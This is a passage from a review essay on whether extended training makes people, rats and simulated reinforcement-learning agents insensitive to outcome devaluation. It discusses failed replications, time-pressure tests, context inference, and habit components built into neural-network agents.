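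Zhang and colleagues' idea is the easiest to apply to a single network because it needs no arbiter. Suppose a policy receives a signal v that is 1 when the food is good and 0 when it is worthless. It computes a score h + gv for pressing the lever, where h is the contribution of the lever itself and g is the weight on the signal. The standard logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−(h + gv)), turns this score into a probability of pressing. With h = −2 and g = 6, the agent presses 98 per cent of the time for good food and 12 per cent of the time for worthless food. If further training raised h to 4 and left g unchanged, it would press almost 100 per cent of the time for good food and 98 per cent of the time for worthless food. D would fall from 0.88 to 0.02, although the signal would still affect the score as much as before.

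These numbers are invented, and whether training moves a real network this way depends on the situations it is trained on. If the food is always good during training, pressing is always right and nothing keeps h low. If the food is sometimes worthless, training will push h back down as long as pressing for worthless food reduces the agent's total reward.

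## When overtraining fails to produce habits, 2009 to 2026

Researchers have struggled to reproduce in people the finding that practice turns actions into habits. In rats, the finding depends on how the animal earns its food and where the test takes place. Models of arbitration are meant to explain this finding, but if animals lose their sensitivity to devaluation only under certain conditions, long training alone is a weak reason to expect the same of an artificial agent.

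### The positive result of 2009

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) were the first to report a training-length effect in people. Hungry volunteers in a brain scanner pressed keys for M&Ms and Fritos corn chips. An image on the screen showed which snack was on offer, and only one key worked at a time. Rewards became available on an interval schedule, every ten seconds on average.

Sixteen people trained on one day and fifteen trained over three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer appealing and went back to the keys for a test without feedback. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

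### Five attempts that found no effect

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that looked for the same effect and did not find it.

In two of them, people pressed a foot pedal to cancel a mild shock or an unpleasant noise. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode or removed one earpiece, so one of the two responses no longer had a purpose. In a third, people earned several kinds of coin by pressing the correct key for each picture, until a "stock market crash" meant that some coins would lose them points. The last two experiments repeated the snack task of 2009, one in New York and one in Amsterdam.

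| Task | People | Training compared | Bayes factor against a training-length effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Avoiding a noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal, in the same people | 4.04 |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | 3.96 |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | 3.71 |

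A Bayes factor of 4 means the results are four times as probable if training length makes no difference to devaluation sensitivity as if it does. A value below 1 favours a difference. The noise experiment slightly favours a difference, but not in the pattern a growing habit would produce, because people with 48 trials differed from people with 4 while people with 96 did not.

The two snack experiments are the most informative because they copied a procedure that had worked. De Wit and colleagues calculated that 16 people would be enough to detect an effect as large as the original, and tested several times that number. In New York, the three-day group made about 8,600 presses in training and the one-day group about 1,900. After devaluation, pressing rates shifted in favour of the snack participants still wanted by 0.66 presses a second in the one-day group and 0.84 in the three-day group.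 In Amsterdam, the shifts were 1.41 and 1.39, respectively.

The procedure differed slightly from the original. De Wit's volunteers did the task outside a scanner, which might have made them less stressed. They were also told at the start of every day that they need not press for food they did not want. In 2009, people were told this only on the first day, so the three-day group took the test two days after hearing it, while the one-day group took it the same day. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from the three-day group remembering the instruction less well.

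Another problem in the New York data is that the one-day group was not very sensitive to devaluation. A training-length effect requires the briefly trained group to be sensitive first. People there had pressed roughly three times a second in training, and the one-day group slowed by only 0.24 presses a second for the snack they had just eaten their fill of, keeping up about nine-tenths of their earlier pressing.

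### Fast habits or weak devaluation

Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, ran the snack task in several laboratories and found no effect of training length. Gera and colleagues (2023) returned to brain scanning in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain*. They trained 61 people for one day and 62 for three, and again the two groups responded alike to devaluation.

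Both teams then sorted their participants by how much their responding had changed after eating. Most people in both groups had barely changed. Both teams concluded that one day of the task was enough to produce habits, in which case two more days would add little.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspect that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it right away, so a full person could sensibly earn some for later, or press to relieve boredom. To remove these motives, the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, and later told participants that one of the two would now reduce their earnings.

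With this clearer devaluation, both the 55 people who had trained for one day and the 52 who had trained for three cut their pressing sharply. The share of people whose behaviour clearly adjusted was larger after three days of training, at 77 per cent, than after one, at 56 per cent. A habit that had reached full strength on the first day cannot explain this. However, the announcement may have prompted people to think about their choices in a way that a full stomach does not, so the result does not prove that the snack version produced no habits.

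Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalyzed the data from the two earlier studies. People whose liking for the snack fell less after eating changed their pressing less, but the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.28. Weak devaluation probably explains some of the apparent habits, but these correlations are too small to show that it explains most of them.

Three days may also be too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days (range 18 to 254) to form an everyday habit. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) argues that laboratories crowd practice into a few sessions in an unfamiliar setting, whereas real habits form over weeks or months. It reports a training-length effect in people who used a smartphone app to earn rewards whenever they chose. Some human evidence therefore supports the effect,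 but the standard laboratory procedure does not reliably produce it.

### Habits that appear only when time is short

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested whether people form habits but suppress them when they have time. They taught people which response to give to each of several images, then changed some of the pairings and taught them the new ones. In the test, people heard four evenly spaced tones and had to respond on the fourth. The image appeared at a random moment before the fourth tone, so people had anywhere from ample time to almost none to prepare their response.

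Practice made people more likely to give the old, now incorrect response, but only when they had little time to prepare. This happened after both 4 and 20 days of practice. With more time to prepare, people gave the new response however long they had practised the old one.

A simple calculation shows how a habit can grow without showing. Let h be the probability that the old response comes out if nothing stops it, and let c(t) be the probability that the person has worked out the correct response within t seconds. The probability of a slip is then:

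h × (1 − c(t))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that practice raises h from 0.3 to 0.9. If people have enough time for c to reach 0.98, slips rise from 0.6 to 1.8 per cent, which a small experiment would probably miss. If they are rushed and c is 0.2, slips rise from 24 to 72 per cent. An unhurried test can therefore measure a person's ability to override a habit more than the habit itself.

De Wit and colleagues describe an earlier avoidance experiment in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder did as well as other people after brief training but made more needless avoidance responses after longer training. They suggest that both groups may have formed habits, and that only the patients had difficulty overriding them.

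Hardwick's test, though, made the old response wrong by changing the pairing, not by devaluing an outcome. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of test directly. They gave two groups the same 1,440 training trials over six sessions, then tested 28 people on changed pairings and 29 on a devalued outcome, with 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare a response.

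The results for the changed pairings replicated Hardwick's. With less than half a second to prepare, people were right on 64 per cent of the changed images and 89 per cent of the unchanged ones. With more time, they gave the old responses much less often.

Time pressure made far less difference after devaluation than after the pairings changed. Even in the shortest window, people correctly held back on about 83 per cent of trials with a devalued outcome, and more time did not improve this. With less time, people also held back more often when they should have responded. After correcting for that, Rafei and colleagues found that an index of habitual responding fell from 0.38 to 0.32 with more time, compared with a fall from 0.50 to 0.10 for the changed pairings. Everyone had trained for the same length of time, so the experiment cannot show whether longer practice would have made either fall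 larger.

The study did suggest another possible reason for insensitivity after long training. People's knowledge of which image led to which outcome fell from 93 per cent correct in the first session to 79 per cent before the test, and those who remembered less tended to make more slips. People who have forgotten which outcome an action earns cannot adjust when that outcome loses its value. In de Wit and colleagues' coin task, by contrast, people knew the outcomes of briefly and extensively practised responses equally well.

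*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) compares moderate training with overtraining. People who had to switch between two sets of learned responses favoured the set they had practised more. This preference was stronger in overtrained people than in moderately trained people when they answered within about a second, but the difference had largely disappeared by two and a half to three seconds.

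Habits could stay hidden in the same way in artificial agents that can compute for longer before acting, such as the recurrent networks that solve more Sokoban puzzles when made to wait. If such an agent passes an unhurried devaluation test after long training, an experimenter should repeat the test with fewer steps of computation before concluding that training had no effect. This precaution is unnecessary for a feed-forward policy, which always does the same amount of computation.

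### How rats lose habits, or never form them

Rats can also recover from a habit. Bouton, Broomer and colleagues (2020) trained rats extensively on an interval schedule, until making the pellets repulsive no longer reduced their lever pressing. Other rats had the same training, except that in the final session the lever unexpectedly delivered a different kind of pellet. Those rats pressed less after the experimenters gave them an aversion to the original pellet.

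Feeding rats an unrelated kind of pellet just before the test had a similar effect. This complicates experiments that devalue food by letting the animal eat its fill, because the meal itself may restore goal-directed control.

Steinfeld and Bouton (2021) changed the surroundings instead, giving rats moderate training in one box and then much more in another. After devaluation, the rats kept pressing in the box where they had trained for longer but pressed less in the original box. In a further experiment, rats also pressed less in a box where they had never trained. The rats evidently still knew about the food after overtraining, because a change of surroundings was enough for them to use that knowledge again.

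Other rats stay sensitive to devaluation throughout long training. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) gave rats 15 sessions with two levers, one for pellets and one for sugar solution. The levers were available one at a time, alternating every few minutes. For one group the average wait for a reward was 15 seconds, and for the other it rose to 90 seconds early in training. After devaluation, only the rats with the longer waits pressed less.

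Those rats had also earned far fewer rewards, about 470 in total against 1,400. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that reversed the totals by changing how long each lever stayed available. Together, the two experiments give four combinations:

| Average wait for a reward | About 470 rewards | About 1,400 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | Sensitive | Insensitive |
| 90 seconds | Sensitive | Sensitive |

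In the second experiment, rats on the lean schedule earned about 700 rewards on each lever and still responded to devaluation, whereas Killcross and Coutureau's rats had become insensitive to it after 500. Neither many rewards nor a high reward rate was enough by itself to make the rats insensitive.

In a third experiment, both levers earned the same pellets, and devaluation had a stronger effect on the lever with the shorter waits, which had delivered fewer rewards in total. This makes the role of reward rate less clear. Hu and colleagues had no briefly trained group, so their experiments show that sensitivity to devaluation can survive long training, but not how much the training changed it.

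Longer training can even make rats more sensitive to devaluation. Hu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Garr and colleagues in which rats that waited 45 seconds on average for food ignored devaluation after moderate training but responded to it after prolonged training. The proposed explanation is that rats take longer to learn that pressing produces rewards when rewards are sparse. An artificial agent that learns slowly could show the same pattern, which is a reason to test more than two amounts of training.

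### Repetition without reward

Where long training does produce insensitivity, arbitration between stored values and planning is not the only possible explanation. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) proposed a habit system that stores no values at all. Each action has a habit strength H in each situation, and after every choice the strengths of all the actions available there change by the same rule:

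H ← H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for the others, and α is a small number that sets the speed of change. Reward does not appear in the rule and matters only indirectly, because a separate goal-directed controller favours rewarding actions and so causes the animal to repeat them.

If an animal repeats one action n times, starting from a strength of 0, the strength becomes:

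H = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

With α at 0.01, an action's strength reaches 0.33 after 40 repetitions and 0.91 after 240. Dividing choices equally between two actions keeps both strengths near 0.5, as in Zhang and colleagues' later model, which uses a similar rule.

An arbiter gives habits more influence as their strengths, H, grow and when reward depends little on what the animal does. In the model, this second condition is why interval schedules favour habits. Making the rat ill away from the lever does not change H.

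On this account, sensitivity to devaluation should decline gradually with practice and then level off. The decline depends on how often and how consistently the animal has repeated the action in that situation, not on how much reward it earned. Because each situation has its own habit strengths, the account fits the return of goal-directed control in an unfamiliar box. It explains the effect of the unexpected pellet less well. The update rule does not allow a surprising reward to weaken a habit, so any such effect would have to come through the arbiter.

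### Insensitivity in an agent that only plans

*Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* (Garrett, Allan and Daw, 2023) simulates a rat that has no habit system and always plans. The rat assumes that the world can be in different hidden contexts with different rules. On each trial, it infers its current context from what it observes and updates only its knowledge of that context.

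Suppose the rat has learned that pellets are pleasant and then falls ill after eating them. It could revise what it knows about pellets in the training context, or it could conclude that it is in a new context, where pellets cause illness, and keep its earlier knowledge unchanged. In the second case, when the lever reappears, the rat infers that it is back in the training context, plans accordingly and presses for a pellet it expects to enjoy.

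Long training makes the rat more likely to infer a new context because it makes the illness more surprising. If the rat starts with one imaginary observation of each outcome, then after 30 pleasant pellets it gives illness a probability of 1 in 32 on the next one. After 60, the probability is 1 in 62. A preference for explanations with few contexts makes this inference less likely, as does a preference for contexts that have been common so far. But the illness trials also lack the lever used in training, and longer training with the lever makes its absence more surprising too.

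Garrett and colleagues ran 20 simulations of each condition, with either 30 or 60 training trials. After 30 trials, simulated rats that had been ill after eating pellets pressed much less than those that had experienced the food and the illness separately. After 60 trials, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The overtrained rats had mostly assigned the illness to a separate context.

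The agents still refused the pellets when offered them without the lever. The lever's absence made the situation resemble the illness trials, so they used what they had learned there. Experimenters normally take such a refusal as proof that devaluation worked and that continued pressing must be a habit, but in this simulation the agents pressed because of planning.

The explanation works best for food that the experimenter devalues in a separate phase. Garrett and colleagues acknowledge that it is less suited to rats that have just eaten their fill, because they are still full during the test, which should discourage pressing in any context. That excludes much of the evidence, including Killcross and Coutureau's experiment. Garrett and colleagues also do not rule out that real habits contribute.

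The two explanations predict different effects of longer training. If repetition alone builds habits, longer training should reduce sensitivity however the experimenter devalues the outcome, as long as the agent has no time to override the habit. If the cause is a separate context, longer training should reduce sensitivity only when the devaluation seems to belong to a context other than the task. An announcement made during the task, just before the test, should then affect an overtrained agent as much as a briefly trained one.

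A network may learn about a devaluation through a weight update. Training it on the spoiled outcome without the action that earns it creates the kind of difference in setting that led Garrett and colleagues' agent to infer a second context. If the network can tell the two settings apart, it might refuse the outcome when offered it directly but still work for it in the original task.

An experimenter could distinguish between the explanations by occasionally delivering an unpleasant outcome during training, without changing the number of repetitions. Later devaluation would be less surprising, so an agent that infers contexts should remain sensitive to it for longer. The habit would grow just as strong under Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's update rule.

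## Devaluation and related tests in simulated agents, 2016 to 2026

Three studies trained simulated agents for different lengths of time, changed the reward and compared what the agents did next. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (Okitsu and Sakai, 2026) used a small planning model. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) used a pair of recurrent networks. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated robot that sees through a camera.

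In each study, the agents with the longest training adjusted least. The studies differ in what the researchers changed and in when they looked at the result:

| Agent | Training before the change | What changed | Learning during the test | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small planner (2026) | 1 to 40 sessions | Value of the food, from 1 to −1 | On in one test, off in another | First 5 minutes |
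| Paired networks (2023) | 100 to 2,000 trials | The lever stopped earning reward | On | End of 750 further trials |
| Camera robot (2024) | 40,000 to 320,000 steps | The goal moved to another exit | On | First two trials, and time to relearn |

The tests of the planner and the robot were close to outcome devaluation. The test of the paired networks measured relearning, because the networks had to learn from experience that a lever no longer produced a reward.

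### Models that include a habit from the start

Older models had already produced habits in simulation by giving the agent a habit system that practice strengthened. In *Active inference and learning*, Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016) simulated agents that weigh several candidate plans. The simulations were based on active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers and expects. Most of the plans are sequences of actions, but one, which Friston and colleagues call the habitual policy, links each state directly to the next regardless of time or context. The agent learns this policy by observing its own goal-directed behaviour.

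The agent treats every candidate as a hypothesis about what it is currently doing, and more probable candidates have more influence on its next action. A habit can therefore gain control when a fixed response to each situation works well enough. The paper's final simulations cover reversal learning, habit formation and devaluation. Friston and colleagues describe habit formation as inevitable once an agent has the hypothesis that habits are enough to reach its goals, but the modellers supplied that hypothesis to this agent.

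Bogacz also built in a habit system, one that learns by copying the goal-directed system's choices. How much each system influences an action depends on how certain it is. In the simplest version of the model, the animal only has to decide how vigorously to perform one action, such as how fast to press a lever. If g is the rate that the goal-directed system recommends and h is the habitual rate, the animal presses at the rate:

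a = (g/Σg + h/Σh) / (1/Σg + 1/Σh)

Σg and Σh are the variances of the two systems, and the system with the lower variance has more weight. In Bogacz's simulation, the habit system's variance started high and fell with training, as the chosen actions came to match its predictions.

Invented variances can illustrate the effect on a devaluation test. Suppose a hungry rat presses at a rate of 2, and its habit has settled at the same rate. The experimenter then feeds it until it wants no more food, so g falls to 0. With Σg at 0.25 and Σh at 10, the rat presses at a rate of 0.05, and its devaluation score D is 0.98. If long practice has reduced Σh to 0.25, the two systems have equal weight, so the rat presses at a rate of 1 and D is 0.5. With this weighting, sensitivity declines smoothly as Σh shrinks and reaches zero only if Σg becomes infinitely larger than Σh.

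### Planning two steps ahead

Okitsu and Sakai wanted to know whether an agent could lose sensitivity to devaluation without two competing systems. Their agent computes a single value for each action. It predicts what will happen over the next few steps, adds up the rewards it expects on the way, and then adds a stored estimate, V, of how good things are from there on:

Q = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V

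Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two actions after it. The discount γ, which makes later rewards count for less, is 0.9. The agent tries every sequence of actions and uses the best one. Looking two steps beyond the current action is just enough to reach the food, because the agent has to approach the lever, approach the food tray and then eat.

Training consisted of 30-minute sessions in a simulated box, where the agent made one decision a second and a reward became available every 30 seconds on average. Forty sessions came to 72,000 decisions. Okitsu and Sakai ran ten simulations at each training length, then changed the value of eating the food from 1 to −1 and measured pressing for five minutes.

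The first devaluation test let the agent keep learning and compared its rate of pressing with its rate at the end of training. The second stopped all learning after training and compared agents whose food had lost its value with agents whose food had not, so it measures immediate insensitivity.

In both tests, the more sessions the agent had completed, the less devaluation reduced its pressing. The loss of sensitivity was gradual, and devaluation still had a clear effect after 25 sessions, even with learning stopped.

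This happens because the two parts of Q develop at different speeds. The agent quickly learns what each action leads to, so planning accounts for most of its early behaviour. V takes many more sessions to learn because it has to estimate future rewards over a long period. Changing the food's value alters r₂ at once but leaves V unchanged, so the change affects a smaller share of the action's value as V grows.

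The agent's choices are very sensitive to differences in value. With Okitsu and Sakai's setting, a value advantage of 0.02 makes one action about 20 times as likely as another (e^(150 × 0.02) ≈ 20). If even a modest stored preference for the lever remains, it could keep the agent pressing for food that it counts as harmful when planning.

The size of the effect should depend on how far the agent plans. Okitsu and Sakai kept the planning depth at two for these simulations, so the formula multiplies V by 0.9³, or 0.73. If the agent planned ten steps beyond the current action, the multiplier would be 0.9¹¹, or 0.31, and the stored estimate would have much less influence. Okitsu and Sakai acknowledge that planning depth affects the balance. They also scored devaluation as the difference in pressing rates, without adjusting for the agent's normal rate, which changed over the early sessions.

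The model is linear and has no hidden layers, so it provides little direct evidence about deep networks. But the mechanism needs neither an arbiter nor a separate habit policy. The agent only has to plan a short way ahead, rely on a learned estimate beyond that point, and account for the devaluation only in the planning part. Chess and Go programs that search some moves ahead and then score the position with a trained network share that basic structure.

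### A default policy that absorbs practice

Moskovitz and colleagues started from a different problem, which was how an agent can use what it learned on old tasks to do better on new ones. Their answer is to keep behaviour simple enough to describe briefly. The agent has two recurrent networks that receive the same inputs. One produces a control policy, π, which chooses the actions. The other produces a default policy, π₀, which learns to imitate the control policy. Training maximises:

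E_π[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

The first term is the control policy's expected reward. L(π₀) measures how complex the default policy is, and L(π|π₀) measures how much more information is needed to describe the control policy once the default is known. λ sets the weight of these two complexity terms relative to reward.

In practice, Moskovitz and colleagues measure the second cost by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as the policies become more different. To keep the default policy simple, they add noise to its weights and penalise it for reducing that noise. The default can then capture only regularities that justify the penalty, and these tend to be the agent's most frequent responses.

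The default policy never acts, because the control policy's output always overwrites it. The default policy affects behaviour only during learning, when the penalty discourages the control policy from moving away from what the default has learned.

To test the effect of practice, Moskovitz and colleagues gave the agent a choice between a lever, which gave a reward of 1 half of the time, and leisure, which always gave a reward of 0.1. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig had used the same task for their model of habits without values. Each network had only five hidden units. The agent trained for 100 to 2,000 trials, in steps of 100. It then had 750 trials in which the lever gave no reward, and it kept learning throughout.

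Moskovitz and colleagues ran two versions of this second phase. In one, leisure paid 0.1 half of the time and 1.1 the other half. They call this omission because the agent now earns the large reward by not pressing. In the other, leisure still paid 0.1 and the reward for pressing stopped. Extinction would describe this version better than their term, contingency degradation, which usually means giving the reward whether or not the animal responds.

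The longer the agent had trained with a lever that delivered rewards, the more it was still pressing at the end of the 750 trials. Removing the default policy weakened this effect.

A short calculation shows how the penalty could hold a response in place. If the default policy stayed fixed, the best control policy would give each action a probability proportional to:

π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/α)

Here r(a) is the action's average reward and α is the weight on the penalty, which Moskovitz and colleagues set at 0.1. Once the lever yields no reward and leisure yields 0.1, the difference multiplies the odds of choosing leisure by e, or about 2.7. Suppose, using invented figures, that the default policy gives the lever a probability of 60 per cent after brief training and 95 per cent after long training. The best control policy would then press the lever 36 per cent of the time after brief training and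 87 per cent after long training.

In the version where leisure gives an average reward of 0.6, the odds are multiplied by about 400 under the same calculation. Even the long-trained agent should then press less than 5 per cent of the time. The penalty can therefore preserve an old response when giving it up would gain little, but it has little effect when the difference in reward is large. It also fades, because the default policy gradually copies the control policy's new behaviour.

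This is slow relearning, and the experiment did not test immediate insensitivity. The reward kept its value, and Moskovitz and colleagues measured the agent's behaviour after it had 750 opportunities to learn that pressing no longer produced the reward. Freezing the weights at the start of the second phase would also have switched off the default policy's influence, since that influence works through learning.

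### The same agent when goals keep changing

Two other experiments by Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that long training with this design need not make an agent inflexible. In one, the agent had to navigate a grid of four rooms to reach a goal, which a cue identified at the start of each episode. The goal was in the top-left corner in 90 per cent of episodes and in the bottom-right corner in the rest. After 30,000 episodes, the agent still went to the rare goal when the cue indicated it, from any starting point.

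When the researchers then removed the control policy and let the default policy act alone, the agent ignored the cue and headed for the common goal every time. The default policy had therefore learned to disregard the goal, although it received the same cue as the control policy. Practice had produced something very like a habit inside the agent, but with both policies active the agent's behaviour remained sensitive to its goal. Occasional trials with the rare goal would have kept the control policy responsive, because ignoring the cue on those trials reduced its reward. The experiment used one training length, so it cannot show whether sensitivity was declining.

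In the other experiment, the agent trained for 40,000 episodes with goals on half of the squares, in a chequerboard pattern. The goals then moved to the remaining squares. The agent found a shortest path to a new goal sooner than a similar agent with no limit on the complexity of its default policy. Reaching the new goals required the same kind of movement through the same rooms, so the simplified default was useful. But when a lever stops producing reward, the default still favours pressing it. Moskovitz and colleagues accept that their mechanism does badly in such cases and argue that it helps on average.

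They also tested how practice affects interference between two tasks, using a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The agent trained for 30,000 trials on one task, then for 45,000 on a second task that used the same two answers. The researchers froze its weights whenever they measured its speed. At first, information from the old task slowed responses on the new task more than the reverse. After 44,000 trials of the new task, the pattern had reversed. Practice can therefore change which input dominates a network's response even when learning is off during the test. However, every correct answer still earned the same reward, so the experiment did not test outcome devaluation.

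### A robot with two sources of intention

Han and colleagues came closest to giving a deep-learning agent the devaluation test. Their robot learns to navigate a T-shaped maze from the images of a 360-degree camera. It can move in any direction, up to a speed limit, so it has to learn how to steer as well as where to go.

At each step the agent forms two versions of what Han and colleagues call an intention, a set of four numbers that a policy network turns into a movement. The habitual intention depends only on what the camera has shown so far, while the goal-directed intention also depends on a goal, an image of the place to reach. In Bayesian terms, the habitual intention is a prior, and the goal-directed intention is the posterior once the goal is taken into account.

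Each version is a probability distribution with an average and a spread, and the agent acts on a combination of the two:

z = (w_p z_p + w_q z_q) / (w_p + w_q), where w_p = 1/σ_p² and w_q = 1/σ_q²

Here z_p is the habitual intention, z_q is the goal-directed one, and σ_p and σ_q are their spreads. 1/σ² is called precision, and the weighting is the same as in Bogacz's model. The weighting also implements Daw and colleagues' idea of arbitration by uncertainty in a neural network, although the two systems share control at every step and neither takes over completely. The habit's share of the total weight, w_p/(w_p + w_q), is the habitual ratio.

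If both spreads are 0.2, each intention has a weight of 25 and the habitual ratio is 0.5. If practice then halves the habit's spread, its weight rises to 100 and the ratio to 0.8. Because the formula squares the spread, moderate gains in consistency give the habit much more control.

The agent computes its habitual intention in a single pass through the network but has to search for its goal-directed intention. It tries 256 candidates, keeps the best 32, generates new candidates from them and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It scores each candidate by how closely the future view the network predicts from it resembles the goal image, with a penalty for differing from the habitual intention.

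That penalty gives the habit a second influence, which the habitual ratio does not capture. The penalty includes the term (μ_q − μ_p)²/(2σ_p²), where μ_q and μ_p are the averages of the goal-directed and habitual intentions and σ_p is the habit's spread. If the averages differ by 1, the term is 2 when the spread is 0.5 and 50 when it is 0.1. A precise habit therefore draws the goal-directed intention towards itself before the agent combines the two. The search also stops early once the combined intention is precise enough. If the habit alone is precise enough, the agent searches for only one round. This stopping rule resembles Keramati and colleagues' rule for when to stop deliberating.

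### The first two trials after the goal moved

Each agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps to gather experience to learn from later. It then trained for 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps, with 50 agents trained separately for each length. The reward was 1,000 for leaving by the left exit and 500 for the right, so the agents learned to go left. Han and colleagues then made the left exit worthless, corrected the agent's stored record of that exit's reward, and replaced the agent's goal image with a view from the right exit.

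The goal-directed intention reflected the change in the goal before the agent had taken a step, but the habitual intention did not, because it has no access to the goal.

Agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps mostly switched from the left exit to the right one in their first two trials. Agents trained for 160,000 or 320,000 steps switched much less. The habitual ratio in those two trials was higher after longer training, mainly because the habit had become more precise. Some agents started towards the left exit and then turned back, so counting only exits misses part of the conflict.

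Early rat studies found the same kind of training-length effect. When two actions bring different outcomes of clearly unequal value, Daw and colleagues' arbitration rule predicts that the agent will stay sensitive to devaluation as training continues, while Keramati and colleagues' rule predicts that it will form a habit. Han and colleagues' agent formed a habit in this situation, even though it weighs its options by uncertainty, as Daw and colleagues proposed.

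The agents could still learn a little during the test. The network updated its weights once every five steps, and a trial lasted at most 60 steps, so two trials allowed no more than 24 updates, compared with about 8,000 in even the shortest training. So few updates could hardly have taught the agents a new route, but the updates drew on memories in which the left exit was already marked as worthless. Freezing the weights would have ruled out any effect of learning during the test. The statistics also somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence, because Han and colleagues counted 100 trials for each training length, two from each of 50 agents, and two trials by the same agent are not independent.

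A more serious alternative explanation is that long training made the agents forget the right-hand exit. The agent's memory holds 8,192 runs through the maze, and new runs replace the oldest. The length of a practised run therefore determines how much of the early exploration remains in memory. If a run takes 20 steps, 80,000 steps of training add 4,000 runs and leave much of the exploration in place, while 160,000 steps add 8,000 runs and displace nearly all of it, and 320,000 steps displace the rest. An agent that has learned only from recent trips to the left might predict poorly how to reach the view in its new goal image. It would then keep going left because its planning had failed, much like the people in Rafei and colleagues' experiment who had forgotten which image led to which outcome.

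The higher habitual ratio suggests that habit played a part. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could let long-trained agents act on the goal-directed intention alone. If they still went left, the more likely cause would be forgetting or the habit's influence on the search. A larger memory would help separate these two explanations.

Han and colleagues ran a test of that kind on 12 agents they had trained with equal rewards at both exits, so that the agents learned to use both. They then froze the weights, gave the agents new goals and let them act on the goal-directed intention alone. The agents usually succeeded, whether the goal was an image of one of the exits, an image of a place partway through the maze, or to see more or less of a colour. Han and colleagues note that this kind of planning needs varied habits, and that an agent may be unable to reach places its habits never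 take it. This could limit an agent that has gone left for 320,000 steps, because its habits vary little.

### Relearning slowed for a different reason

After the first two trials, the agents kept learning until they had adapted to the new rewards. Han and colleagues compared agents with 80,000, 160,000 and 320,000 steps of earlier training, and found that agents with more earlier training took longer to reach 80 per cent of the best possible performance.

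During relearning, the habitual intention became more uncertain in the agents with the longest training, and its share of control fell lower than in the others. This suggests that their slow relearning was not due to a stronger habit taking longer to wear away. These agents came to rely more on the goal-directed intention, which was itself slow to adapt. Over the first 100,000 steps after the change, they also had the largest training losses in the part of the network that predicts what the camera will see and keeps the two intentions close together. Han and colleagues suggest that the tie between the two intentions may have slowed the goal-directed one.

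The same agents showed both kinds of inflexibility, and a different part of the system seems to have caused each. In the first two trials, the long-trained agents gave more weight to habit than the others did. Over the following tens of thousands of steps, they gave less weight to habit than the others did but still took longer to adapt. An experimenter who had measured only relearning time might have attributed the slow adaptation to habit.

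### The habit pathway came with the design

These experiments show that an agent with a suitable habit pathway can lose sensitivity to devaluation through practice, but not that an ordinary network would develop such a pathway. Han and colleagues built the pathway into their agent. They gave the agent a habitual intention that could not receive the goal, trained that intention to match the goal-directed one, and gave it more control as it became more precise. This design did not guarantee a loss of sensitivity, since practice might have made the goal-directed intention precise just as quickly.

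This design is a reasonable model of a rat, since Killcross and Coutureau's results from rats with brain damage suggest that a rat has something like two pathways. A standard policy network has no such division, so practice could make it insensitive to devaluation only by weakening the effect of its goal input or by building a preference strong enough to outweigh that input.

Moskovitz and colleagues assumed somewhat less. Their default policy received every input that the control policy did, including the cue for the goal, and learned to ignore the cue because responding to it would have made the policy more complex. The network therefore learned its insensitivity to the goal, but the researchers built in the default policy, the pressure to keep it simple and the penalty for departing from it.

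Other reinforcement learning methods also penalise an agent for departing from a reference policy. In some, the reference is fixed, and in others it learns from the agent's behaviour, as in Moskovitz and colleagues' model. Their explanation applies only where the reference learns, because a fixed reference does not change when the agent practises a response, so its influence does not grow with training.

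The most direct way to find out how much of the effect depends on the habit component is to remove it. Han and colleagues did not do this in their devaluation test, where the four groups differed only in how long they had trained. Moskovitz and colleagues did compare agents with and without a habit component, but for relearning. They also compared agents with and without a default policy on a task in which the chances of reward from two options drifted over 3,000 trials. Only the agent with a default policy tended to repeat its earlier choices regardless of what they had earned.

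In the lever task, removing the default policy weakened the effect of long training, but Moskovitz and colleagues do not claim that it eliminated the effect. Some slowing could come from ordinary reward learning, because an agent that has learned to press almost every time rarely tries leisure and so has few chances to discover that leisure is now the better choice. Long training can also reduce a network's capacity to learn anything new, whether or not it has a habit pathway.

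## Why longer-trained networks are slower to change, 2022 to 2026

Long training can leave a neural network worse at learning something new than a fresh network with random weights. Plasticity is the machine-learning term for a network's ability to learn from further training. Psychologists described a decline in plasticity in small artificial networks around 2000, and researchers have reported it in deep reinforcement learning since about 2020.

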